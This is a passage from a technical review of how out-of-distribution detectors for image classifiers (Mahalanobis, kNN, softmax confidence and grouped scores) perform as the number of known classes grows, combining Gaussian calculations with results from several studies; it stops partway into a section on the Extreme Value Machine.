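where $a_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, as in the earlier estimate for random directions. The formula treats the squared distances as normally distributed. After a correction for their skew, the nearest of 10 means is at a squared distance of about 41, and the nearest of 1,000 at about 32.

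An input from the new class scatters around its class mean just as known inputs scatter around theirs. If a known mean is at squared distance $\delta^2$ from the new class's mean, the input's squared distance to that known mean averages $100+\delta^2$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200+4\delta^2}$. The known class nearest to the new one would therefore accept about 19% of the new class's inputs with 10 known classes and about 34% with 1,000.

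These figures leave out all the other classes. An input's scatter can place it close to a class that is not the nearest to its mean, and 1,000 classes give many chances for this to happen. Once an input's position is fixed, its distances to the randomly placed means are independent, so the formula for $P_K$ with varying $p(x)$ gives the full rate. This rate is 11% for a single known class, 34% for 10 and 75% for 1,000. If the classes were independent, the 11% would grow to 68% with 10 classes and to nearly 100% with 1,000.

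With 1,000 classes, the old threshold also flags slightly fewer known inputs, 4.6% instead of 5%. Resetting the threshold to flag 5% again lowers it by less than one unit, and the detector still accepts about 73% of the new class. Reducing that to 34% again would require a threshold of about 108, which would flag more than a quarter of known inputs.

In this example, assigning each known input to the nearest of the 1,000 means would give the right label about 93% of the time. A network can therefore classify well and still have little room between its classes for anything new.

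For simplicity, the example assumes that every class has the same round Gaussian shape, that the detector has the exact means and covariance, and that the new class is placed in the same way as the old ones. Real unknown classes may resemble known ones more than chance would suggest, or less.

### Separation and dimension

The next table repeats the calculation for other settings, always with a threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs.

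| Directions | Average squared distance between means | To the nearest of 10 | To the nearest of 1,000 | New-class inputs accepted, 10 known classes | New-class inputs accepted, 1,000 known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 41 | 32 | 34% | 75% |
| 100 | 100 | 82 | 65 | 1% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 47 | 44 | 81% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 119 | 112 | 105 | 35% | 57% |

In 1,000 directions with the same average separation of 50, the separation of the nearest mean falls only from 47 to 44 as classes are added, because random distances vary less relative to their average when they sum contributions from more directions. The detector still performs badly, even with 10 classes. The squared distances from known inputs to their own mean now have a standard deviation of 45, up from 14, so a separation of 50 no longer stands out from this variation.

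The last row corrects for this by moving the classes apart until the rate with 10 classes is about the same as in the first row. Increasing the number of classes to 1,000 then raises the rate to 57% instead of 75%. More dimensions therefore weaken the effect of the number of classes but do not eliminate it. As in the packing results, the effective dimension matters, not the width of the layer.

Separation matters more than dimension here. At a squared distance of 200 in 100 directions, a thousand classes would accept practically none of the new class's inputs. So the second claim about crowding is mathematically true, but how much it matters in practice depends on the measured distances and spreads.

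### One covariance or many

So far we have assumed that the spread of each class is known. In practice, the detector estimates the covariance from training features, and adding classes changes what it has to estimate.

A shared covariance is the average of the classes' own covariances, weighted by their numbers of examples. It fits well if all classes have the same shape. If two classes with equal numbers of examples have variances of 1 and 9 along some direction, their shared variance is 5. An unknown input four units from the narrow class's mean in that direction then contributes 3.2 to the score, instead of the 16 it would contribute under that class's own variance. A known member of the wide class, six units from its mean, contributes 7.2 instead of 4. The shared covariance makes the detector too lenient around narrow classes and too strict around wide ones. Such mismatches can become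 more common as classes become more numerous and varied, though a new class shaped like the average causes none.

Fitting a separate covariance to each class avoids the mismatch but requires far more data. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries. It is also singular (it has no inverse) unless the class has more examples than there are features, because $n$ examples vary around their own mean in at most $n-1$ directions. ImageNet has between 732 and 1,300 training images per class. With 2,048 features, every class's estimated variance would be exactly zero in at least 749 directions, and computing the Mahalanobis score would require dividing by zero. Software can ignore those directions or add a small constant to the variances, but both fixes replace information missing from the data with an assumption.

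Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, compared both approaches with the Euclidean score and with a diagonal version, which keeps a separate variance for each feature and class but ignores correlations between features. They used a ResNet-101 with 2,048 features for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169, another convolutional network, with 1,664 features for CIFAR-100. The AUROCs on the two near-unknown tasks were:

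| Score | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 unknown | CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 87% | 73% |
| Diagonal, per class | 86% | 70% |
| Full covariance, shared | 78% | 66% |
| Full covariance, per class | 86% | 69% |

The shared covariance did worst in both columns, but with CIFAR-100 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown, it reached 82%, against 75% for the Euclidean score. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that none of these scores is best in general.

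The Euclidean score fell by 14 points from the first column to the second, slightly more than the shared-covariance score did. The Euclidean score doesn't use a covariance estimate, so poor covariance estimates cannot be the main reason for the lower figures with 100 classes. The architecture and the difficulty of the task also differ between the columns, so the number of classes may not be the reason either.

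Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), by contrast, write in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* that Euclidean distances often fail in high-dimensional feature spaces with many classes, and they present the shared covariance as the remedy. But they did not test a Euclidean detector, and the results of Maciejewski and colleagues show that using the shared covariance can make detection worse.

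### Errors of estimation

Even a covariance matrix that has an inverse can be misleading. By chance, the training examples vary too little along some directions, and the detector then overestimates how unusual new examples are along them. For Gaussian features, the average squared distance of a new known input from a model fitted to $n$ examples is approximately

$$d\times\frac{n}{n-d-2}$$

whereas for the training examples themselves it is exactly $d$. With $d=2000$ and $n=5000$, new inputs average 3,336 instead of 2,000, which is a distance of 58 instead of 45.

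Maciejewski and colleagues simulated this case, which roughly matches a ResNet-101 with CIFAR-10's 5,000 images per class. They concluded that the detector cannot recognise outliers closer than about 62 to the model, because new inputs from known classes can be almost that far away. With 20,000 examples, the limit fell to about 50.

A developer can remove the bias toward flagging known inputs by setting the threshold on held-out inputs, but the extra noise remains. Maciejewski and colleagues moved the outliers 8 units away from the known data and used a t-statistic to measure how well the model separated the two groups. It rose from 39 with 5,000 training examples to 154 with 50,000. Much of that rise is an artefact, because a t-statistic also grows with the number of test inputs, which they increased along with the training set. The formulas for Gaussian data reproduce both values closely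 and imply that AUROC improved only from about 71% to 76%.

The damage can be much greater when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. In another simulation, Maciejewski and colleagues used two known classes with 1,000 training examples each, 2,000 dimensions and a shared covariance. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 50%, no better than guessing. The local outlier factor, which compares how densely points lie around an input with how densely they lie around its neighbours, stayed above 80% on the same data. With 10,000 examples per class, the Mahalanobis score did nearly as well as the local outlier factor.

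Tests on real networks support the same conclusion. Maciejewski and colleagues compared how far training and test images were from the models of their own classes. On CIFAR-10, the average t-statistic for the difference was 40 with a covariance per class and 9 with a shared one. The Euclidean distance also gave 9, so this smaller gap probably comes from the network, which fits its training images more tightly than new ones.

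If every new class brings its own examples, adding classes improves the estimate of a shared covariance, because it is fitted to more data. A per-class covariance uses no examples from other classes, so its estimate stays as poor as before. For a shared covariance, the formula gives an inflation of only 0.2% with ImageNet's 1.28 million images and 2,048 features, and about 4% with the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Estimation error therefore cannot explain why a shared-covariance detector would get worse as well-sampled classes are added. It matters more when there is little data in total, or when developers fit each class separately.

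### The numerical failure at 1,000 classes

An early attempt to use the Mahalanobis score on ImageNet failed. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) reported that with 1,000 classes they consistently got "not a number" errors, which indicate an undefined calculation. They attributed these errors to high condition numbers. The condition number of a covariance matrix is its largest variance along any direction divided by its smallest. Inverting the matrix magnifies rounding errors by up to this factor, and single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits. If the variance is ten million times larger along one direction than along another, the computed inverse can be meaningless.

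This explanation does not require a thousand classes. A shared covariance matrix is the same size for any number of classes, and its condition number depends on how unevenly the features vary around their class means. A ten-class network whose features have collapsed along many directions could therefore have the same problem. Separate covariance matrices for each class would be singular on ImageNet because each class has too few examples, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether they used shared or separate ones.

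Roady and colleagues tested the method in the same year on a ResNet-18 trained on 500 ImageNet classes, using one covariance shared by all the classes. They call the adaptation straightforward, apart from the extra computing and memory. The score detected the other 500 classes better than chance but not well, with an AUROC of 69%, against 79% for the highest softmax probability. On a network trained on 217 kinds of places, the score reached 71% on the held-out kinds, against 59% for the highest softmax probability.

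Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, evaluated 44 ImageNet models and describe Mahalanobis methods as among the most effective at that scale, though inconsistent from model to model. They link the inconsistency to variation in the lengths of feature vectors (discussed in a later section). *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (February 2026 version) still cites the early failure as a sign that such methods can become unstable with many classes. Since later work ran the method on 1,000 classes, it is better to treat the failure as a problem with one implementation.

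### How the background of the relative score widens

The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to a single background Gaussian, and adding classes changes that Gaussian too. Its covariance $\Sigma_0$ is the sum of the spread within classes and the spread between them:

$$\Sigma_0=\Sigma+\sum_c\frac{N_c}{N}(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of examples of class $c$. Suppose a new class with mean $\mu_{\text{new}}$ and covariance $\Sigma_{\text{new}}$ makes up a fraction $w$ of the enlarged training set. The background covariance becomes

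$$\Sigma_0'=(1-w)\,\Sigma_0+w\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}+w(1-w)(\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_0)(\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_0)^\top$$

The last term widens the background along the line from the old overall mean to the new class. The first term shrinks the old variance slightly, so the background gets wider in a direction only if the new class is far enough from the old mean in that direction. A new class near the old mean makes the background narrower.

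In the example with 100 directions and an average squared distance of 50, ten class means span only nine directions. The background variance is about 3.5 along those nine and stays at 1 along the other 91. With 1,000 classes, it averages 1.25 along all 100, because roughly the same total increase in variance is spread over more directions.

When new classes begin to use a direction, the subtraction no longer fully cancels displacements along it, so some displacements that the relative score used to ignore can now affect it. But the relative score still takes a minimum over classes, so each additional class mean makes it easier for an unknown input to be accepted. In the example, the relative score accepts roughly 15% of the new class's inputs with 10 known classes and about 30% with 1,000. These rates are much lower than the plain score's 34% and 75%, but the relative score's rate still doubles.

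The relative score does better because it removes noise. Ren and colleagues showed this with a simulation in 1,024 dimensions, where two known classes and the outliers differed along only one. The plain score had an AUROC of 83%, while the relative score separated the outliers from the known classes perfectly.

They also tested the distance to the background Gaussian on its own. Its AUROC was 84% with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown, but 53%, close to guessing, with the datasets swapped so that 100 classes were known. This drop would be expected if many varied classes widened the background, because unknown inputs would no longer lie outside the overall cloud of known ones. Subtracting the background distance therefore discards useful information with 10 classes and almost none with 100. Consistent with this, the relative score improved on the plain one by 1 point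 with 10 known classes and by 6 with 100. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the pattern supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Nearest neighbours

The kNN score avoids the covariance problem but still depends on a minimum. For an unknown input $x$, let $q_c(x)$ be the probability that a stored example of class $c$ lies within the threshold distance. The expected number of stored examples within that distance is

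$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_c N_c\,q_c(x)$$

and the detector accepts $x$ if at least $k$ of them are there. Every new class adds to this sum or leaves it unchanged.

A larger $k$ protects against a few stray examples, but not against small contributions from many classes. Suppose each class has on average 0.01 stored examples within reach of the input, and $k$ is 5. With ten classes, the expected total is 0.1, and if the examples fall independently, the chance that at least five are within reach is less than one in ten million. With a thousand classes, the expected total is 10 and the chance is 97%. The real change is less abrupt because examples of one class tend to lie together.

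Raising $k$ along with the number of classes would counteract this, up to a point. If $k$ exceeds the number of stored examples per class, some of a known input's $k$ nearest neighbours must come from other classes. This increases the distances of known inputs and therefore the threshold.

On at least one network with 1,000 classes, the fitted covariance seems to have caused more errors than taking the minimum distance over many classes. *In or Out?* tests an EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet images. On several test sets, the plain and relative Mahalanobis scores both reached error rates of 100%, while kNN stayed below 10% on every one. All three scores search the same 1,000 classes for something close to the input, so the number of classes cannot by itself explain the difference. But kNN also scales all feature vectors to the same length, so the comparison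 does not show whether it did better by avoiding the covariance or by removing differences in length.

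## Experiments that train on more classes at once

Confidence scores become much worse at detecting unknown inputs when a classifier is trained on more classes. In the clearest experiment, the share of unknown images that the detector accepted rose from 17% with 50 known classes to 77% with 1,000. This is only indirect evidence about distance detectors, because softmax confidence has a weakness that distances lack. Two studies increased the number of classes in steps, but neither measured a Mahalanobis or kNN score at each one.

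### From 50 classes to 1,000

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, trained a ResNetv2-101 (a 101-layer convolutional network) to classify random sets of 50 to 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 700 training images per class. Their detector used the highest softmax probability. At every step, they tested it on the same unknown images, which showed 110 plant species, natural scenes from two collections, and textures. They chose categories outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so these images stayed unknown however many classes the network learned. As the number of classes grew from 50 to 1,000, the average FPR95 rose from 17.3% to 76.9%. On the plants alone, it rose from 21% to 63%.

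The training set also grew, from 35,000 images to 700,000. In a variant, Huang and Li kept the total at 35,000, which left only 35 images per class at 1,000 classes. The FPR95 on plants then rose by 57 points instead of 42. Fewer images per class made detection worse, but most of the increase occurred even when every class had 700 images.

Training length may also have contributed to the rise in FPR95. Huang and Li describe a schedule of 20,000 steps with 512 images each. If they used it for every subset, the network trained on each image nearly 300 times with 50 classes and about 15 times with 1,000, which could have left it less confident about known images with 1,000 classes. This difference disappears in the 35,000-image variant, where the FPR95 rose even more, so training length alone does not explain the increase.

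It is unclear how much of the network Huang and Li retrained for each number of classes. They describe the sweep as training on subsets, but they also say that all their experiments use networks already trained on the whole of ImageNet, and that the main experiments retrain only the final layer. If the sweep also retrained only the final layer, each image had the same feature vector at every step, and even the 50-class detector used features learned from 1,000 classes. The increase would then come entirely from the final layer and would not show what happens when a network learns its features from more classes.

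### Why softmax confidence suffers

The softmax turns a network's outputs into probabilities that add up to 100%, so similar classes have to share the probability. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, credits this explanation to Hendrycks and colleagues. When many classes look alike, a classifier may give an image from a known class a low top probability because it cannot tell which of them is right.

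Suppose a 50-class network gives a photograph of a terrier an output of 10 for "terrier" and 0 for every other class. The top probability is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+49}\approx 99.8\%$$

An unknown object with an output of 6 for one class and 0 for the rest has a top probability of 89%, so the detector correctly ranks it as less familiar than the terrier. Then someone adds five classes for similar dog breeds, each with an output of 9.5 on the terrier photograph and 0 on the unknown object. The terrier's top probability drops to 25%, while the unknown object's drops only to 88%. The detector now ranks the terrier as less familiar than the unknown object, although the photograph's output for "terrier" is still 10.

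A distance detector with fixed features would not make this mistake, because adding other breeds does not move the photograph away from the terrier class mean. Sharing and crowding both increase the FPR95, the first by making known inputs look less familiar and the second by making unknown inputs look more familiar, so a rise in the FPR95 isn't enough to tell which one caused it.

If the problem is that similar classes share probability, scores that avoid this sharing should hold up better with many classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier write that using the highest raw output instead of the highest probability improved AUROC by more than 10 points in some large-scale tests but made little difference on CIFAR-10. Huang and Li's results with 1,000 classes are more mixed. The energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the outputs, is also unaffected by how similar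 classes share probability, but its FPR95 was 71%, only 6 points lower than that of the softmax score. KL matching compares an input's whole set of class probabilities with a typical set for each known class, so a terrier whose probability is divided among six breeds can still match the usual pattern for terriers. Its FPR95 was much lower, at 54%.

Sharing therefore probably explains part of the decline, but the energy score's result makes it doubtful that it explains all of it.

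### Grouping similar classes

Huang and Li's remedy is to ask first whether an image belongs to a broad group. They divide ImageNet's classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and compute a separate softmax within each one. Every group also has an extra class called "others". A photograph of a dog trains the network to answer with the right breed in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven, so ordinary training images serve as outliers for the groups they do not belong to. An unknown image should get a high probability of "others" in all eight groups. Written so that a higher score means less familiar, the score is

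$$S_{\text{MOS}}(x)=\min_k\, p^{\,k}_{\text{others}}(x)$$

where $p^{\,k}_{\text{others}}$ is the probability of "others" in group $k$.

With 1,000 known classes, this method gave an average FPR95 of 40% and barely changed classification accuracy (75.2% with or without grouping). It was also less sensitive to the number of classes. From 50 to 1,000 classes, its FPR95 on plants rose by less than 5 points, compared with 42 points for the softmax score. When the total number of images was held at 35,000, however, its FPR95 on one of the scene collections rose by 39 points.

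Huang and Li also varied the number of groups while keeping all 1,000 classes. They formed the groups from ImageNet's hierarchy of meanings, by clustering the average features of the classes, or at random. The table gives the average FPR95.

| Groups | By meaning | By features | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 53% | 66% |
| 8 | 40% | 59% | 68% |
| 36 | 42% | 67% | 67% |
| 225 | 68% | 72% | 76% |
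| 789 | 81% | 78% | 81% |

Using 789 groups instead of 8, with the same known classes, doubled the FPR95 in the first column. The score takes a minimum over groups, so more groups give an unknown image more chances to pass as known. Small groups also bring back the problem with look-alikes, because a terrier that could be one of several breeds may get a fairly high probability of "others" in each breed's group. Having few groups is not enough, since eight random groups of unrelated classes did much worse than eight groups based on meaning.

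These experiments include one distance detector, the Mahalanobis score, but only with all 1,000 classes. Its average AUROC was 62% and its FPR95 was 82%, worse than the softmax score. On plants, its AUROC was 46%, worse than guessing. On textures, its FPR95 was 52%, better than the softmax score (83%) and the grouped score (60%). This is consistent with the earlier finding that much of the Mahalanobis score's strength is in detecting far unknowns. Its average AUROC is lower than the 69% that Roady and colleagues measured with 500 ImageNet classes, but they used a different network and different unknown images, so the two results do not establish a trend.

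### A sweep with the energy score

Ding and Pang (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Disentangled Foreground and Background Features*, ran a similar experiment with 200, 300, 500 and 1,000 random ImageNet classes. They compared the energy score with their own method, which trains the network to label each part of an image as either one of the known classes or background. Their detector also uses the background output, so it can flag an image as unfamiliar because of either its main object or its setting.

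Both scores got worse as the number of classes increased, though the new method stayed ahead. The energy score's decline matters for the softmax explanation because shared probability does not affect that score. Ding and Pang call large numbers of classes a general challenge for existing detectors and leave it to future work. Their standard network had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which has roughly 21,000 categories. If they used it for the sweep, it had already learned features from far more classes than any subset contained.

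Their results on smaller datasets are another reason to be cautious when comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. The background output on its own had an FPR95 of 2.6% on house numbers when CIFAR-10 was the known data, and 26.6% when CIFAR-100 was. On photographs of places, the figures were 4.4% and 26.6%. This score is computed without finding the class nearest to the input, yet it also became much worse with 100 classes. Classification accuracy fell as well, from 97% to 86%.

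### Which detectors lead at each class count

In a study revised in February 2026, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many more kinds of detector. They used four sets of known classes: CIFAR-10, SuperCIFAR-100 (the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100), CIFAR-100, and TinyImageNet (200 classes). On each set, they trained a VGG-13, a small convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet. They sorted the unknown datasets into near, middle and far using CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with captions. They then ranked the detectors and identified the groups that did not differ significantly from the best in a statistical test.

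On the convolutional networks with 10 or 20 classes, the best scores were the energy score, the highest raw output, and NNGuide, which multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to the nearest training examples. With 100 classes, a score based on the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries was also among the best. With 200, the best were NNGuide and class-typical matching, which takes the cosine between an input's feature vector and the weight vector of the closest class. Scores based on the classifier's outputs did best on near unknowns, while those based on feature geometry did best on middle and far ones.

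Class-typical matching is similar to the nearest-class detectors of the earlier sections, but it uses angles instead of distances. On these networks, it rose to first place among the detectors as the number of classes grew. If crowding were the main problem, it should have dropped in the ranking instead. But the ranking only compares detectors with one another, so class-typical matching could have become worse in absolute terms and still ranked first because the others declined more.

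Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the success of class-typical matching to neural collapse. They measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between class means. On the convolutional networks, this measure was between 0.008 and 0.010 for the three CIFAR datasets and only 0.002 for TinyImageNet. So the network with the most classes also had the tightest classes, and according to the theory, extra classes should do little damage when classes are tight. On the transformers, the measure was between 0.012 and 0.015 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.037 for TinyImageNet, where class-typical matching was less successful.

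The two leading scores on the transformers also depended less on the kind of unknown. GradNorm, which uses the size of the gradients in the final layer, improved relative to the others as the number of classes grew. The other score, which measures how badly a curved, low-dimensional model of the training features reproduces a new input, was stronger with fewer classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tested the Mahalanobis score but do not name it as a leader for any number of classes.

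They also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs each input through the network 50 times with different units switched off. With 10 known classes, the best results came without it on eight of nine test sets, but with 200 classes they came with it on all nine. A single pass may give a less reliable score when a network has many classes to tell apart, so noise in the scores could explain part of the decline with more classes.

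### Twenty labels or a hundred

SuperCIFAR-100 and CIFAR-100 look ideal for isolating the effect of the number of labels. If both contain the same pictures, sorted into 20 or 100 classes, any difference in results must come from how the network learns the labels. On a frozen network, a kNN detector would give identical results for both, because it compares an input with stored examples and ignores their labels.

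Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measure performance by AUGRC, the probability that an input is both a failure and accepted, averaged over all thresholds. Lower is better. A failure is a known image that the network misclassifies in the first row below, and an unknown image in the other rows. Each entry is the lowest AUGRC, in thousandths, for any combination of detector and training method.

| Test images | 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 20 (SuperCIFAR-100) | 100 (CIFAR-100) | 200 (TinyImageNet) |
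|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 4 | 145 | 53 | 91 |
| Textures | 88 | 159 | 121 | 147 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 134 | 216 | 181 | 189 |
| Places | 159 | 263 | 210 | 218 |
| House numbers | 287 | 346 | 323 | 340 |

Every result was worse with 20 labels than with 100. The four networks rank in the same order in every row as in the first, so detection followed the difficulty of classification, not the number of classes. The order is also the same for the two other unknown datasets that all four networks were tested on.

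Part of this pattern comes from how AUGRC is calculated. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier calculate it for unknown images, they leave out the known images that the network misclassified. If unknown images make up a share $\pi$ of those that remain, even a perfect detector has an AUGRC of $\pi^2/2$, because it must accept the unknown images too as the threshold loosens. With 10,000 unknown images, this minimum is 139 thousandths if the network classifies 9,000 known images correctly, and 195 thousandths if it classifies only 6,000 correctly. A less accurate classifier therefore gets a worse AUGRC even if its detector separates known from unknown images equally well.

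The images probably weren't equivalent either. The first row implies that the 20-class network almost certainly made more mistakes, even though 20 broad labels should be easier to classify than 100 narrow ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also measured the distance between the training and test images in CLIP's feature space. For SuperCIFAR-100, it was 0.075, more than 20 times the distance for CIFAR-100. The test images of SuperCIFAR-100 must differ from its training images in some way that those of CIFAR-100 do not, so comparing the two datasets does not isolate the effect of the number of labels.

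### Distances to the nearest class in CLIP

To sort the unknown datasets, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also recorded each dataset's average angular distance to the nearest known class mean in CLIP's feature space. They used the same CLIP model throughout, so comparing these averages across sets of known classes shows how the distance to the nearest class changes while the feature extractor stays fixed.

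| Test images | 10 classes | 20 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| LSUN (scenes, resized) | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| House numbers | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Places | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 0.98 |

When the number of classes rose from 10 to 100, images from every unknown dataset tested at both sizes moved 8% to 15% closer to their nearest class mean. Known images moved only 5% closer. Crowding harms detection when unknown images move closer by a larger proportion than known ones, as they did here. From 100 to 200 classes, images of places and resized scenes moved closer, while images of house numbers moved farther away.

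The 20-class column suggests that the number of labels matters less than the range of objects they cover. Dividing 20 broad classes into 100 narrow ones brought known images 14% closer to their nearest class mean, because the mean of a narrow class is more representative of its images. The unknown images in the table moved only 3% to 4% closer, so on these figures the extra classes made known and unknown images easier to separate. The unusual test images of SuperCIFAR-100 probably exaggerate this advantage, though they don't affect the distances of the unknown datasets. Moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, by contrast, adds many new kinds of object, so some of the new class means can be close to unknown images that were far from every CIFAR-10 mean.

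These are averages in CLIP's feature space, not in that of the trained classifiers. They don't measure how much the distances vary or how many unknown images a detector would accept. A classifier trained on 100 classes could also learn features that undo the effect.

### When more classes do not hurt

Detection is not always worse with more classes. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, the 2022 paper introducing the OpenOOD benchmark reported that detection was sometimes better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, despite ImageNet's greater complexity. ImageNet has larger images and a much bigger training set, so better features may have outweighed the effect of the extra classes, as with the pre-trained transformer of Ren and colleagues.

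The training loss can affect how well a network separates unknown images from known ones, even when the number of classes is fixed. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Motorial Prototype Framework for Open Set Recognition*, trained a small network on the ten handwritten digits with several different losses and plotted the features of known and unknown images. In the plots, unknown images overlapped with the digits after ordinary softmax training, but overlapped much less when the loss pulled each class into a small ball around a learned central point. If changing the loss alone can have this effect, a fair comparison of networks with different numbers of classes requires training methods that keep the classes equally compact.

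### Adding classes also adds similar classes

Larger random subsets of ImageNet contain more classes that closely resemble one another. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and a random draw of 50 classes includes about six of them. A network trained on all 1,000 classes must therefore make much finer distinctions, which lowers its confidence in known images and may also change its features. Drawing classes that are all equally different from one another would avoid this, but neither Huang and Li nor Ding and Pang did so.

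Unknown images also get relatively nearer to the training classes as more classes are added. If five of ImageNet's 1,000 classes resemble a particular unknown plant, a random draw of 50 classes leaves out all five about 77% of the time, while a draw of 500 does so only 3% of the time. Even a distance detector with no chance matches would therefore get worse with more classes.

The CLIP distances have the same ambiguity. Places could be closer to CIFAR-100 than to CIFAR-10 because CIFAR-100 includes outdoor scenes, or because the nearest of 100 class means is usually closer than the nearest of 10. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding only classes that do not resemble the test unknowns, while keeping the number of images per class and the number of passes over them the same. If unknown inputs still moved closer to the known classes than the known inputs did, resemblance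 could not be the reason.

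## Experiments that add classes to a frozen network

Freezing the network gives the cleanest test of crowding because the features of old classes and unknown inputs don't move. But the main experiments either mix detection with classification or report one average over the whole period when classes are being added. The closest to a direct measurement comes from a system that doubled its number of classes, from 50 to 100 in one test and from 100 to 200 in another. Its detection score was about one point lower when it had learned more classes before the unknown inputs arrived.

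### What can still change

If detection gets worse after an engineer adds classes to a frozen network, the cause must be the new class means, a refitted covariance or a change in the set of unknown inputs. Changing these one at a time shows how much each contributes.

If adding classes only adds new class means and changes nothing else, no input gets farther from its nearest class. At a fixed threshold, the detector therefore accepts at least as many unknown inputs as before and flags no more inputs from the old classes. AUROC can still rise or fall, because known inputs can also get closer to their nearest class.

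Such an experiment also takes little compute, because the distance from each test input to each class mean has to be computed only once. These distances form a table with one column per class, and the scores are computed from the columns for the known classes, whether there are 50 or 500. A researcher can therefore average results over hundreds of random orders of adding the classes.

*TRACE* (2026), a method for classifying time series, has the same property. It freezes the feature extractor and trains a separate autoencoder (a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) for each new class. An input gets the label of the class whose autoencoder reconstructs its features with the smallest error. Old autoencoders never change, so the error $e_k(x)$ of an old class $k$ on an input $x$ stays the same after each update. If the system flagged inputs whose smallest error was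 above a fixed threshold, it could accept a previously flagged unknown input only if a new class's autoencoder brought the smallest error down to the threshold or below.

### The nearest-non-outlier rule

Bendale and Boult gave the first formal account of recognition with a growing class list. In their scheme, the system flags unknown inputs, people label them, and the system adds the new classes. Their nearest-non-outlier rule gives each class $i$ a score proportional to

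$$1-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\lVert W^\top x-W^\top\mu_i\rVert$$

where $W$ is a matrix learned from the initial classes so that distances separate them well, and $\tau$ is a radius. The input gets the label of the class with the highest score, unless no class has a positive score, in which case the system calls it unknown. In other words, it accepts an input that lies within $\tau$ of some class mean. To add a class, the system averages the new examples and appends the result to its list of means. $W$ and $\tau$ stay as they were.

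Their theorem on open space risk, which is the fraction of accepted territory that lies far from all training data, covers any score of the form

$$M(x)=\sum_j c_j\,M_j(x),\qquad 0\le c_j\le 1$$

where each $M_j$ decreases with distance from known data. For any level $\delta\ge 0$, some threshold on $M$ keeps the risk at or below $\delta$. The idea of the proof is that each term has a threshold at which it accepts only territory close to known data, and combining finitely many such regions adds no open space. The result also holds for the maximum over classes, which is what the nearest-non-outlier rule uses, and for linearly transformed features such as $W^\top x$. If the transformation discards dimensions, though, any remaining risk can grow exponentially with their number when measured in the original space.

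Softmax probabilities do not meet the theorem's condition. If a classifier weights each class by $e^{-d/2}$, where $d$ is the input's distance from the class mean, an input at distances of 100 and 120 from two class means gets a probability above 99.99% for the nearer class, although it is far from both.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable threshold exists for a given list of classes, but a $\tau$ chosen for the first 50 classes may not work for 500. Each new class adds another ball of radius $\tau$ to the accepted region, even if the class itself is much more compact than the ball.

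To test the rule, Bendale and Boult split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 that the system could learn and 500 that stayed unknown. The features were counts of local image patterns, not the output of a neural network. In one experiment, the system started with 50 classes and added 50 at a time until it had 200. In the other, it started with 200 and added 100 at a time until it had 500. Bendale and Boult chose $\tau$ by treating some of the initial classes as unknown, and considered only values at which the system recognised at least 90% of known images.

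Without unknown images, the nearest-non-outlier rule lost accuracy gradually as classes were added, at about the same rate as an ordinary nearest-mean classifier. With unknown images, it lost much less accuracy than the ordinary classifier, which can't reject any image as unknown. With 500 known and 500 unknown classes, Bendale and Boult report an improvement of almost 74% over the ordinary classifier.

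They also noticed that the rule's accuracy with and without unknown images converged as the class list grew. They took this as a sign that open space risk may limit how many classes a system can add. But the convergence could simply reflect the falling share of unknown images in the test. Suppose a system labels 60% of known images correctly and flags 45% of unknown ones, however many classes it knows. With 50 known and 100 unknown classes of equal size, its overall accuracy is 50%, which is 10 points below its accuracy without unknown images. With 200 known classes, its overall accuracy is 55%, and the gap has halved only because unknown images now make up a third of the test instead of two thirds. The same effect could hide crowding, because a system that accepted more unknown images as it added classes could still have a higher overall accuracy.

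### Boundaries that shrink

*The Extreme Value Machine* (2015) repeats the 50-to-200 experiment with features from AlexNet, an early deep image network. Its method gives every stored example its own boundary, fitted to the distances between that example and the nearest examples of other classes. The probability that an input $x$ belongs with the stored example $x_i$ is

$$\Psi_i(x)=\exp\left(-\left(\frac{d(x_i,x)}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right)$$

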